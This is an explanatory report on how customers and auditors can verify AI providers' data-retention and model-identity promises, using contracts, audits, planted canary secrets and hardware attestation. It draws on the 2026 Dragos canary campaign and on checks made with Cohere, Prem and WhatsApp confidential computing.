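# How customers and auditors can verify what an AI provider does with their inputs

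## What providers promise about inputs and what could count as evidence

When people use a large language model over the internet, their text (the prompt) goes to a provider, the company that runs the model and answers requests to it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Many customers reach providers only through a gateway, a reseller or router that passes their requests on. One gateway, OpenRouter, processes roughly 25 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, according to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026).

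The strongest promise that providers commonly make about prompts is zero data retention (ZDR), under which they do not keep prompts or answers once they have processed the request. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI also says that its staff cannot review the content and that it trains on business customers' data only if they opt in. A more ordinary promise, and one that is easy to overlook, is that the model on the price list is the model that answers. Customers see only their request and the answer, and almost everything these promises cover happens in between.

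### The path of a prompt

When a programmer's coding assistant sends a question about the company's source code through a gateway, the request carries the model's name, the conversation so far, some instructions and often the output of tools. TLS, the encryption that also protects ordinary web pages, protects the request only as far as the gateway, which decrypts it and opens a new connection to the provider. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that the gateway therefore holds the whole exchange in readable form for the length of each request, including passwords and keys, and that its operator could copy or rewrite any of it.

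Each gateway sets its own policy for what it does with this access. OpenRouter keeps prompts only if the customer opts in to logging. But it says it screens all traffic, including ZDR traffic, for child sexual abuse material, and sorts a small sample of prompts into categories for its statistics. It also stores metadata, such as token counts, for every request.

Another company may also run the servers that first receive a customer's requests. OpenAI, for example, has Cloudflare, a network company, decrypt requests to its US and EU addresses. If the model calls an outside tool, whoever runs that tool gets whatever the model sends it, under another retention policy.

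The prompt then reaches the server, where the main processor (CPU) prepares the text and hands it to a GPU, the chip that does most of the arithmetic. The prompt must be decrypted here because the arithmetic requires the actual values, and methods for computing on encrypted data are still too slow for large models, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains. On an ordinary server, the prompt is therefore readable in memory, and the people who administer the machine can access it. They may work for a cloud company rather than for the provider. According to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, a cloud company has unrestricted access to the memory of the ordinary virtual machines it hosts.

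A provider can keep several kinds of data after it returns an answer. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and answers, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or a threat of harm requires it. Zero data retention (ZDR) keeps customer content out of those logs but does not cover every feature. Even with ZDR on, uploaded files and saved conversations stay until the customer deletes them. OpenAI may also cache encrypted intermediate results on the GPU machine for up to 24 hours, to avoid recomputing opening text that prompts share.

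Providers want logs mainly for safety review, because some misuse only shows up across many requests. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze of OpenAI gives the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. OpenAI has previewed a safety system with zero retention, while Anthropic requires logs. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in force since June 2026, it keeps prompts and answers for its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers who previously had ZDR. By default no employee can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation, for instance after an automated system flags it, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

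OpenAI's alternative, Private Safety Processing, uses automated systems to look for patterns across interactions while the content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI receives only a signal about the type of activity. The two companies' policies are closer than this difference suggests. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from particular customers for particular models after written notice and, in severe cases, to have people read what its classifiers flag. Anthropic now offers some eligible customers temporary ZDR on Fable 5.2, the newest generally available model under its retention rule, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. It intends this as an interim measure until customers can hold the monitoring data themselves.

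Finally, a provider may train its models on inputs. OpenAI has not trained on API data by default since March 2023. For consumer chat products, *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in language models, found that all the major providers trained on users' data unless they opted out. Anthropic's opt-out system also extended retention from 30 days to five years for users who did not opt out.

### The claims

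A customer might want to check five claims:

1. The provider does not store the prompt or the answer. Much depends on the word "store". OpenRouter has decided that holding a prompt in a memory cache does not count as retaining it. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, ZDR or not.
2. No employee reads them. In practice this usually means no employee outside a defined review procedure.
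3. The provider does not train on them.
4. Only the stated software processes them. Services that run on specially protected hardware make this claim, and most others do not.
5. The named model answers.

A trained model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Quantization stores those numbers at lower precision, which saves memory and money but can change the model's answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) defines model substitution to include serving a quantized copy, a smaller model from the same family (8 billion weights when the customer paid for 70 billion), a version with extra training, or a different model altogether. The definition applies regardless of the provider's intentions.

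A model name can be accurate without identifying a specific version. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that DeepSeek has offered a model called "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has used that name for several successive versions. Only two of the nine providers examined in the paper published a central list of which dated version each such name currently points to. A provider can also change the hidden instructions, safety filters or routing of requests without changing the weights. Whether the result still counts as "the named model" depends on what the provider promised.

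### Something happened here, or it happened nowhere

The five claims differ in scope, which matters more than their subject. Two of them, that a certain machine ran certain software on a request and that a certain model produced an answer, each concern one event in one place, and evidence from that place can settle them. The other three, that nobody stored a prompt, read it or trained on it, concern every place the prompt passed through and every copy anyone could have made there.

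Tests from outside have difficulty detecting whether a provider stores inputs. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 resellers for answer quality, compliance with tool restrictions and billing. It did not measure whether they stored conversations, because a reseller can store everything and still return correct answers. An outside test can sometimes show that a leak happened. For example, a tester can plant a canary, a unique fake secret, in a prompt and wait for someone to use it, as HD Moore did in a campaign that made news in November 2026. Use of the canary shows that someone read the prompt, but the prompt may still be stored in a log even if nobody uses the canary.

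A claim that nobody kept a copy of a prompt is easier to verify when fewer places could hold one. Suppose the customer encrypts the prompt so that only one machine can decrypt it, and the software on that machine cannot write the prompt anywhere else. The claim then becomes mostly a claim about that machine. This works only if the prompt stays encrypted until it reaches the machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic contrast this design with one in which the operator's ordinary servers decrypt the prompt before forwarding it to the protected machine, which gives the operator access to it along the way.

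### Hashes, signatures and protected hardware

A hash is a short string that a standard calculation produces from a file of any size. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and with a good hash function nobody can in practice construct two files with the same hash. A hash of a model's weights therefore identifies that exact model, and a quantized copy has a different hash.

A digital signature on a piece of data is made with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that data, but the signature does not show whether the signed statement is true.

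Ordinary encryption covers data at rest on a disk and data in transit over a network. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023), from an industry group called the Confidential Computing Consortium, describes data in use as what remains to be protected. It proposes doing this with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer that the hardware isolates and encrypts so that the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter what runs in it. Some TEEs protect a single program. Newer ones, such as Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine, so developers don't have to rewrite their software. For a language model, the protection has to extend to the GPU, since the prompt travels there and back.

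A TEE is not much use to a customer who can't tell what software is running in it. So the hardware computes a measurement, which is a hash of the software loaded into the TEE, and signs a statement containing this measurement and details of the chip. This process is called remote attestation, and a customer's program can check the signed statement before it sends anything. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) supplies the standard vocabulary. The machine is the attester, and whoever appraises its evidence is the verifier. The customer who acts on the result is the relying party. An endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the hardware.

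Birkholz and colleagues also distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of a system, from trust, a choice somebody makes about it. Attestation offers evidence of trustworthiness, but the customer still has to decide whether to trust the system. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says the user has to trust the hardware supplier.

The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold, including hardware, firmware and software. A TEE is supposed to shrink the TCB by leaving out the host's operating system and the people who run it. But ANSSI warns that cloud companies often put their own software inside the confidential virtual machine, and that the attestation may not measure all of it. Chipmakers also state explicitly that they do not undertake to resist physical attacks.

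As Xie and colleagues stress, a valid attestation proves which code is running but not that the code is benign. A program that logs every prompt can still get a valid attestation. The measurement becomes informative once someone has audited the source code and can rebuild from it the exact software whose hash the hardware signed. Some services also keep a transparency log, an append-only public record of every version they may run, which lets an auditor check later what ran on a given day.

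### Kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it shows | Whom the checker must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's word | What the company says it does | The company and its suppliers |
| A contract | What the company owes, and what the customer can claim after a breach | The company to comply, and someone to notice if it doesn't |
| An auditor's report | What the auditor found in the systems and period examined | The auditor, and the company for whatever it supplied |
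| A test from outside | How the service behaved on the test requests | The tester's method, and the service to treat other requests the same way |
| A hardware attestation | Which software ran on which kind of chip | The chipmaker, the people with physical access, and whoever reviewed the code |
| A cryptographic proof | That a specific model produced a specific output | The proof system and its software, and whoever published the model's fingerprint |

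A gateway's zero data retention (ZDR) label only repeats the provider's own claim. OpenRouter, for example, copies each provider's stated policy into its listings and lets customers restrict their requests to endpoints whose policy is ZDR. Because the filter relies on the stated policy, a provider that retained data despite a ZDR policy would still pass.

Auditors can check more than a provider's written policy, but how much more varies widely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies' safety and security. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They could rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. The best current practice is at level one. Any finding can also go out of date within days or weeks as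 the company changes its systems.

Cryptographic proof requires the least trust in people. A zero-knowledge proof can guarantee that a particular model produced an output, but it slows the model down by several orders of magnitude, according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a paper from the AI risk research institute MIRI. It also can't verify claims about storage, because whoever computes the proof has access to the prompt and could keep a copy.

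### Who is checking

Not everyone can get every kind of evidence. Customers can see their own requests, the answers and the bills. They can plant canaries and compare answers, and where a service offers attestation, they can refuse to send anything until they have verified it. Large customers can also negotiate, and they may have to, since OpenAI grants zero data retention (ZDR) only on approval.

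A hired auditor can examine internal records and interview staff, which customers can't do, but the auditor depends on the company under examination. Brundage and colleagues note that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information.

Outside researchers work from public documents and an ordinary account. Working this way, Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers and found none that published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it serves is the one described in its safety documents. Six of the nine had terms of service that restrict benchmarking, or that forbid competitive uses in ways that may discourage independent testers.

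A regulator may have the legal power to demand what the others can only request, but its interests can conflict with the customer's. Some of the checks in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) involve rerunning part of a past workload to see whether the results match. This requires stored prompts, which a provider that keeps its ZDR promise will not have. The proposal reduces the conflict in two ways. Companies could store only a sample, chosen by hash, and owners of small amounts of data could vouch for it themselves. The second option makes model substitution harder to detect, because small users might not notice if the provider processed their data with a somewhat smaller model than it claimed.

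## Testing data promises with contracts, audits and planted secrets

Most customers start with the terms they signed, the audit rights the law gives them, and auditors' reports on the provider. These are easy to check and determine who is liable when something goes wrong, but they can't stop anyone from copying a prompt. In November 2026, a security company published a large test that detected both intruders and companies in the supply chain using prompts in ways customers had not agreed to.

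### Whom the contract binds

A zero data retention (ZDR) clause binds the company that signed it. If a customer signs with a gateway, the provider behind it owes the customer nothing directly, so the customer depends on the gateway's agreement with the provider. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), by the anoni.net community, points out that requests sent through a gateway often pass through more than one company before reaching the server that runs the model.

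Some gateways are open about how little they can check. Tangle's *Zero Data Retention (ZDR)* explains that when a customer switches ZDR on, the gateway sends requests only to providers that have agreed to delete all request data immediately after processing. The gateway skips the operators on its network because they self-report which provider they use, and Tangle cannot verify those reports.

Settings also matter, because similar-sounding ones do different things. OpenRouter has a ZDR filter on endpoints (the entry points that providers offer for particular models) and a separate setting, off by default, that excludes providers that may store data. Turning off training in the account settings excludes only providers that train on prompts, so a provider that stores prompts for another purpose can still receive the request.

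Exceptions, such as OpenAI's for uploaded files and saved conversations, narrow the promise further. A customer who suspects a breach of the remaining terms still has to prove it, and nearly all the evidence is on the provider's machines.

### The right to audit

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives some customers a way to obtain that evidence. Under the law, a controller is a company that decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor is a company that handles the data on the controller's behalf. A business that sends its clients' details to a language model is usually the controller, with the provider as its processor.

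Article 28 of the GDPR requires a contract between the data controller and the processor. The processor must delete or return the personal data when the service ends, whichever the controller chooses (Article 28(3)(g)). It must also give the controller all the information needed to demonstrate compliance with the article, and "allow for and contribute to audits, including inspections" by the controller or an auditor appointed by the controller (Article 28(3)(h)). The processor needs the controller's authorisation before it brings in a subcontractor. It must impose the same data protection duties on the subcontractor and remains liable if the subcontractor fails to meet them.

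Article 28(3)(h) of the GDPR gives controllers a legal right to audit their processors, but the right has gaps. It covers only personal data, so it may not help a company worried about its source code. It also doesn't cover a private person chatting with a consumer app, who is not a controller who has hired a processor. And a provider that uses data for its own purposes, such as training, becomes a controller for that use, so the right doesn't apply to it.

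The GDPR also doesn't specify how deep an audit goes, how often a customer may ask for one or who pays. Providers' standard contracts settle these points, usually to the provider's advantage. They commonly offer an outside auditor's existing report first and allow an inspection only under narrow conditions, such as after a breach. A small customer of a large provider will probably get only the report.

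### What a SOC 2 auditor samples

That report is often a SOC 2, a format the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants maintains for companies that handle other companies' data. The provider describes its system and lists its controls, the procedures and settings it uses to meet a set of criteria. An accounting firm then gives an opinion on them. Only the security criteria are required, so a report may leave out the confidentiality and privacy criteria, which bear most directly on stored prompts. It's worth checking which ones a report covers.

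A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also assesses whether they worked over a period, commonly three months to a year.

Suppose a provider lists as a control that its logging system discards the content of ZDR requests. The auditor would typically interview the engineer in charge, look at the configuration and ask for a list of every change to the logging software during the period. The auditor would then draw a sample from that list, often a few dozen items, and check that somebody had reviewed and approved each change. The auditor would do much the same with lists of employees who gained or lost access. If any sampled changes lacked approval, the report would list them as exceptions for customers to read.

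An audit is better evidence than the provider's word, since an outsider has looked at internal records. But the auditor does not normally follow a prompt through the system or search the disks for copies. The samples come from lists the company produced, so they cannot include a copy the company never recorded. The audit also covers only the systems the provider describes, which may not include a team's test environment. Many reports exclude suppliers such as cloud hosts, so the customer has to find those suppliers' own reports.

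A SOC 2 report is also a poor way to learn of an intrusion that the company has not noticed, because the auditor examines how the company handled the incidents it recorded.

### When a court overrides deletion

A court can stop a provider from deleting data that it intends to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. On May 13, 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in the federal court in Manhattan, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had asked it to delete and data that privacy laws required it to delete. The news publishers suing OpenAI wanted the logs as possible evidence of how ChatGPT reproduced their articles. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its commitments to users, whose deleted chats it normally erased within 30 days. In June, District Judge Sidney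 Stein let the order stand.

According to OpenAI, the order affected the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, along with API customers who had no ZDR agreement. It did not affect business customers with ZDR, because OpenAI had no logs of their requests to preserve.

On October 9, 2025, Wang approved the parties' joint proposal to end the order and release OpenAI from preserving new logs as of September 26. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside and continue preserving logs from accounts linked to web domains that the publishers had flagged. So some users who had requested deletion in the summer of 2025 still did not get it after the order was lifted.

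A promise to delete data in 30 days is much weaker than a promise never to store it, because during those 30 days a court can order the provider to keep the data, and the provider may have to comply. Contract terms and audit opinions can't prevent this.

### Two million prompts with planted secrets

Planting canaries requires no cooperation from the provider, only a record of which secret went into which prompt. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, did this from July to November 2026, and its chief research officer, HD Moore, published the results on November 19. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), based on about two million prompts, reports that three providers were breached, prompts were stolen and zero data retention (ZDR) settings were ignored.

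Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, lists the canaries planted in the prompts: keys for Amazon's cloud service AWS, server names, web links and passwords, none of which existed anywhere else. Dragos could detect the use of each kind in a different way. The AWS keys were valid but belonged to an empty account, so Dragos could see every attempt to use them and a thief would find nothing to steal. Opening a link left a trace on a web server, and trying a password left one on a test machine.

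Dragos could then connect each trace to a request. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes a couple of hundred AWS keys, each of which Dragos had sent to one provider in one request. When somebody tried one of the keys, the researchers knew which prompt that person had seen, when Dragos had sent it and to which provider.

#### The three breached providers

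Attackers had stolen data from inside at least three providers, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach dated from mid-July. The providers, which Dragos has not named, processed real customers' requests alongside the planted ones. Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied the real requests too, according to Constantin (2026) in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*.

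The couple of hundred keys belong to the largest breach. Dragos had sent them during a few short windows in late October, and the attacker took every request from those windows. The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran, so the attacker must have been copying traffic where it first arrived rather than reading the model server's logs.

The attacker tested some keys within hours, searched the AWS account for more credentials and tried to add users to keep access. One attacker appears to have been inside two of the providers at once, because one rented server used secrets from both. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a ZDR flag. Moore wrote that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

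#### Resellers who logged prompts

Other leaks happened without a break-in. Dragos also sent prompts through an inference marketplace, which routes each request to the reseller with the lowest price. Resellers there can log the full contents of every request they handle. Dragos found that some did this and then tried to use the planted secrets.

They looked like individuals on home internet connections. One of them, in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed the login attempts by hand, then tried several of the planted AWS keys from the same computer. Dragos had sent one of those keys through a different router, not to the marketplace. That router's operator was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers, and has since told Dragos that it stopped.

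Dragos also traced about 2,000 routes that requests took and found several hundred systems it could not identify. One seller was adding about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. A customer who had signed only with the first company in a chain handling these requests could not have identified the others from the contract.

#### ZDR settings that made no visible difference

The clearest evidence that a privacy setting did not work concerns a Chinese AI lab that Dragos did not name. Between July and October, the lab's systems opened the secret links in more than half of the planted prompts sent to its models. Among requests marked as ZDR or "no data collection", the share was about two-thirds, no lower than the average. It should have been close to zero if the lab had honoured the flags.

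The same automated system opened the links even when Dragos sent the prompts to US companies that resell the lab's models, so at least the links were reaching the lab. A program on another cloud service also tried to copy private code repositories mentioned in the prompts, but only when the prompts had gone to the lab's models.

Some canary links were opened weeks or months after they were sent. A large US provider was still opening one more than two months after a single request to its search service. Someone posted another link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos had sent the prompt. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of that link, and so concluded that whoever posted it was reading a stored copy of the prompt. A log containing only the full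 link would explain the posting just as well, but in either case somebody had kept part of the prompt for more than three weeks.

### What the companies replied

MiniMax, a Chinese developer of language models, said on November 24 that its security monitoring system had extracted web links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. It acknowledged that OpenRouter had identified some of these requests as zero data retention (ZDR). MiniMax said it had recorded only links and IP addresses, had deleted the links from the logs and had disabled the mechanism on the forwarding routes it had confirmed. It reported no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties in the requests it checked.

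Two days later Reuters reported that Dragos had identified MiniMax as the company whose systems exposed users' data, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026) says unidentified parties opened the links, while MiniMax attributes the visits to its own scanner.

The scanner plausibly explains much of what Dragos saw. 송 (2026), in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*, reports that the test links sent to MiniMax models were opened 40 to 130 hours after the requests, a delay that would fit a machine working through a backlog of logs. The scanner would be less likely to explain an attempt to copy private repositories from another company's cloud. Even by its own account, MiniMax stored part of the content of requests whose senders had asked it to store nothing.

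Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax models, was more cautious than MiniMax. It told users of three of those models on its platform to treat every secret they had sent as exposed and to revoke any keys and passwords.

Together AI, a US provider, collected samples of customers' prompts for software testing, mostly on four days in June and July, and kept them in a private online repository. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the company's AI coding agents then published a credential for that repository by mistake, and an outsider used it to download the samples, which included five of the planted credentials. Together AI says it was authorized to collect the samples. A SOC 2 audit can easily miss a copy like this because it is kept outside the system that answers customers.

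Novita, another provider, published a privacy notice about MiniMax requests on its platform. Phala, which runs models on attested hardware, published a preliminary report on its own breach, while others have disclosed nothing publicly.

### OpenRouter's response

On November 22, OpenRouter removed three providers from its platform, took ZDR status away from 125 endpoints and notified all potentially affected customers, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). The 125 included providers that the researchers had flagged and others that OpenRouter removed as a precaution, so 125 is not a count of endpoints caught leaking. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

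As of December 1, OpenRouter had not named the three providers it removed, and nothing published so far shows that they are the same three that Dragos found breached.

OpenRouter is now adapting Dragos's method to run such tests continuously and is checking network paths for providers that forward requests to third parties. A provider whose endpoint lost ZDR status must supply "appropriate assurances and validation" to get it back, though OpenRouter has not said what would be sufficient. This is still a substantial change, because the ZDR label previously reflected providers' own stated policies, and a provider can now lose it because of how it behaves.

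### How much a canary can prove

Someone using a planted AWS key is about as strong as outside evidence gets, because nobody guesses such a key by chance. If the secrets had leaked from Dragos's own records, keys sent to many providers at many times should have turned up together. In the largest breach, however, the stolen keys had been sent to one provider during a few short periods. Two companies have also confirmed parts of the findings. MiniMax admitted opening links from ZDR requests, and Together AI found planted credentials among its stolen samples.

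An opened link is weaker evidence than a used key because security scanners and search tools open links automatically. A visit may mean only that a program processed the prompt. A visit one second after the request could be part of answering it, but a visit weeks later means that somebody stored at least the link.

It can also be hard to tell which company leaked a request. A canary identifies the request, but every company along the route could read it. Dragos narrowed down the source by comparing prompts sent through different US hosts. The same scanner appeared whichever host received the prompt, but only when the prompt was for the Chinese lab's models, which points to the lab rather than the hosts. A customer with a few canaries and one gateway could not make this comparison.

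#### When nothing happens

A canary gives the customer much less information if nobody uses it. It reveals a stored prompt only if someone looks through the stored data, notices the secret and tries it while the tester is still watching. A provider could keep every prompt for ten years in an archive that nobody opens without triggering any canary.

Planting more canaries lets a tester set a tighter limit on how often someone steals a secret and tries it, but not on how often the provider stores a prompt. If a tester plants *n* independent canaries and sees none used, a standard statistical rule puts the upper limit on the rate of use at about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 1,000 unused canaries, the limit is 0.3% of prompts.

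Leaks are also not independent of one another. In the largest breach, Dragos caught the attacker through a couple of hundred requests out of about two million, or roughly one in 10,000. A tester who spread 1,000 prompts over the same services and months in the same way would have expected 0.1 hits from that breach, and would most likely have concluded that nothing was wrong. The thefts Dragos detected there also fell within a few short windows, which a tester sending one canary a week could easily have missed.

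OpenRouter's continuing tests can therefore justify removing an endpoint's ZDR status, but they can't by themselves justify restoring it, because an endpoint that secretly stored everything would pass. Similarly, customers who follow Dragos's advice to plant canaries in their own traffic can detect some leaks, but they can't confirm this way that the provider deleted their data.

#### A breach is not the same as a broken promise

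A used canary doesn't always prove that a provider lied about retention. In the largest breach, the attacker copied requests as they arrived. The provider's security failed, but it may still have kept its ZDR promise by deleting every request on schedule.

MiniMax, by contrast, says that no outsider broke in and that its system worked as designed, but the design stored links from requests marked ZDR. Together AI's case falls between the two. An outsider took the samples, but could do so only because the company had chosen to keep them. Whether keeping them broke a promise depends on the terms that applied to those requests. The marketplace resellers may not have broken any retention promise, if they never made one.

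The distinction affects what a customer should do next. If the provider broke its promise, it can fix its logging, and the customer may have a claim under the contract. If an intruder copied traffic as it arrived, it would have helped to encrypt the prompt so that it could be read only inside a machine whose software the customer had checked beforehand. Stricter retention terms would not have prevented the copying.

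## Checking an attestation before sending a prompt

A customer can use a program that sends a prompt only after verifying what software the receiving machine is running. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes one such program for Model Vault Encrypted, a service in which Cohere runs its language models in confidential virtual machines. The program is a proxy (a go-between for network traffic) on the customer's side, and it sends nothing if a check fails. Prem, another provider, puts the checks in a software library. WhatsApp runs the checks on the user's phone before sending messages to a service that summarises them, according to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026).

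A published audit of WhatsApp's service also shows what goes wrong when a check is missing. The security company Trail of Bits examined the service before launch and found 28 problems, eight of them severe (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). Meta fully fixed 16, partly fixed four, and deliberately left the other eight, all minor, as they were.

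### A fresh number and a genuine chip

The customer's program first generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, and sends it to the service. The TEE passes the nonce to its processor, which puts it in an attestation report and signs the report. If the report contains the same nonce, the processor must have signed the report after the customer asked for it.

Without a nonce, a client can't tell an old report from a new one. WhatsApp's reports originally contained neither a nonce nor a timestamp. An attacker who broke into one TEE once could have saved its report and keys, then used them indefinitely on a fake server anywhere in the world. Trail of Bits points out that this would have made a brief break-in permanent. Meta now includes a nonce from the client in every report.

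The program then has to check who signed the report. On AMD's processors, the chip signs it with its own unique key. An AMD signing key certifies the chip's key, and AMD's root key certifies the signing key. WhatsApp has the root key built in, along with lists of certificates that AMD has revoked. A customer who skipped this step would accept a report that anyone could have written and signed with their own key.

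The chip maker's signature shows only that the report came from a real chip. Prem warns its customers that the signature doesn't show whether the software on that chip is an approved release.

### Firmware and debug mode

Real chips can run old firmware with known security holes, so the program also compares the firmware's version numbers with a minimum. WhatsApp's client made this comparison, but it took the numbers from the report, so firmware that an attacker had compromised could have reported a newer version than the one installed.

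An AMD chip derives its signing key from a secret fused into the hardware and from its firmware versions, and AMD's certificate for that key lists the same versions. Compromised firmware can't forge the certificate, so a client can rely on the versions it lists. After the audit, Meta changed the client to read the versions from the certificate.

The report also has a field that shows whether debug mode is on. Debug mode helps developers by letting the host (the computer that runs the virtual machine) inspect the virtual machine from outside, but this defeats the purpose of a TEE. The chip is still real and the signature is still valid in debug mode, so a customer who ignores this field could send prompts to a machine whose owner can read them.

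### The measurement

Next, the program compares the measurement with the published one. Without this check, any software running on a real, up-to-date chip would pass, including software written to copy every prompt.

The client has to get the expected measurement from a source other than the machine it is checking. Cohere publishes signed policies that list the approved measurements, and a public log records each release. Prem's library gets its expected measurements from a signed registry. Meta submits hashes of its software to a log that Cloudflare keeps, and WhatsApp refuses to connect to software without proof that its hash is in that log. In all three cases the provider chooses what to approve, so a match shows that it is running software it approved, but not what that software does with a prompt.

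A match also covers only what the hardware measured, so comparing hashes can't reveal problems in anything the measurement left out. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's system loaded some configuration settings after the measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have used them to run extra code, such as a program that recorded every message, without changing the hash. The measurement also left out tables that describe the computer's hardware to the operating system, and a malicious host could have altered these to reach protected memory. Meta now restricts the settings, and its startup software verifies the tables.

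### The GPU and the encryption key

The GPU produces its own report, which can be verified using NVIDIA's certificates. A customer who checks only the CPU's report would not know whether the prompt then goes to a GPU with its protection switched off or its firmware altered.

The CPU and GPU reports must also come from the same machine, since otherwise a genuine GPU in another building could supply the GPU report. Prem's GPU challenge ties the GPU's evidence to the CPU's report. If several GPUs serve a model, all of them must pass, and the library rejects duplicates. GPU evidence is optional in Prem's report format, so a customer should confirm that it was included. Meta's confidential virtual machine instead checks the GPU while starting up and shuts down if the check fails, so the phone relies on the measured software to have checked the GPU.

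The software inside the TEE generates a key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory. It puts the public key, or a hash of it, in a field of the report that the chip signs but does not interpret. As the last step, the customer's program checks that field and encrypts the prompt to the public key.

Without this step, the customer would have proof that a suitable machine exists, but not that the prompt is going to it. The host could present a true report from a real TEE together with a key that the host controls. In Cohere's system, load balancers (machines that distribute requests) can route the request but not read it, because only an attested machine has the private key.

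Customers can also have the right software and still not run the check. Prem's library has a setting that turns the check off, and one of its functions fetches the evidence without checking it. Even in normal use, the library reuses a successful result for 30 seconds instead of repeating the check for every request.

### Who appraises the evidence

RFC 9334, the standard that defines attestation's terms, describes two models. In the background-check model, the customer receives the raw evidence and has a verifier appraise it. In the passport model, the machine sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a signed token, and presents the token to customers. Cohere uses the background-check model on AMD processors and the passport model on Intel processors.

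On AMD chips, the proxy is the verifier. It sends a nonce, checks the report against AMD's certificates and applies Cohere's published policy. For the GPU, it relies on an online NVIDIA service, which compares the GPU's measurements with NVIDIA's reference values and signs a verdict. NVIDIA is therefore the only external verifier the customer relies on, as Cohere says, but the customer also has to trust AMD, which made the chip and certified its key. Both the proxy and the policy come from Cohere, so a customer who doesn't inspect them, or have somebody else do so, is trusting Cohere to verify its own service.

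On Intel CPUs, the Intel Trust Authority service sends the nonce and checks the CPU's evidence against a policy registered with it. Here too, NVIDIA's service checks the GPU. If everything matches, Intel issues a token that is valid for a few minutes. The proxy verifies Intel's signature and the expiry time but sends no nonce of its own, so the customer learns only that the machine passed within the last few minutes.

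This is less work for the customer, but it requires trusting Intel both as the maker of the chip and as the judge of its evidence. Intel partly addresses this by letting a customer submit a token and get back cryptographic proof that the services that issued it ran unmodified code inside Intel SGX, an older kind of TEE. This would help against a rogue employee at the verification service, but not if the customer doubts Intel itself, because the proof still relies on Intel's hardware.

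### Reading Cohere's report

Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* lists the fields that the two kinds of processor return and the values to expect.

| What to check | AMD SEV-SNP on Microsoft's Azure cloud | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Debug mode disabled | Debug mode disabled, and "is debuggable" false |
| Firmware | Version numbers at or above the policy's minimum | Status "UpToDate", with a date and any security advisories |
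| First software loaded | Launch measurement | MRTD |
| Later software | Registers PCR4, 5, 8, 9 and 11 | RTMR0 to RTMR3 |
| Freshness | The proxy's nonce | The token's issue and expiry times |

The AMD report also shows whether software could move the virtual machine to another host, and whether threads share processor cores, which can leak information between programs. Cohere expects a "no" to both. The GPU fields, which are the same on either processor, include the GPU's model, whether it started securely, whether debugging is off, and whether its firmware matched NVIDIA's reference values.

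On Intel, the registers follow the order in which the machine starts. As the hardware builds the virtual machine, it calculates MRTD, which covers the virtual firmware that launches the machine. RTMR0 covers that firmware and its configuration. RTMR1 and RTMR2 cover the kernel (the core of the operating system), the startup parameters and other parts of the system. RTMR3 is for whatever loads at runtime, such as the software that runs the model and its settings. A new kernel would change RTMR1 or RTMR2, and a change to the model-serving software should appear in RTMR3.

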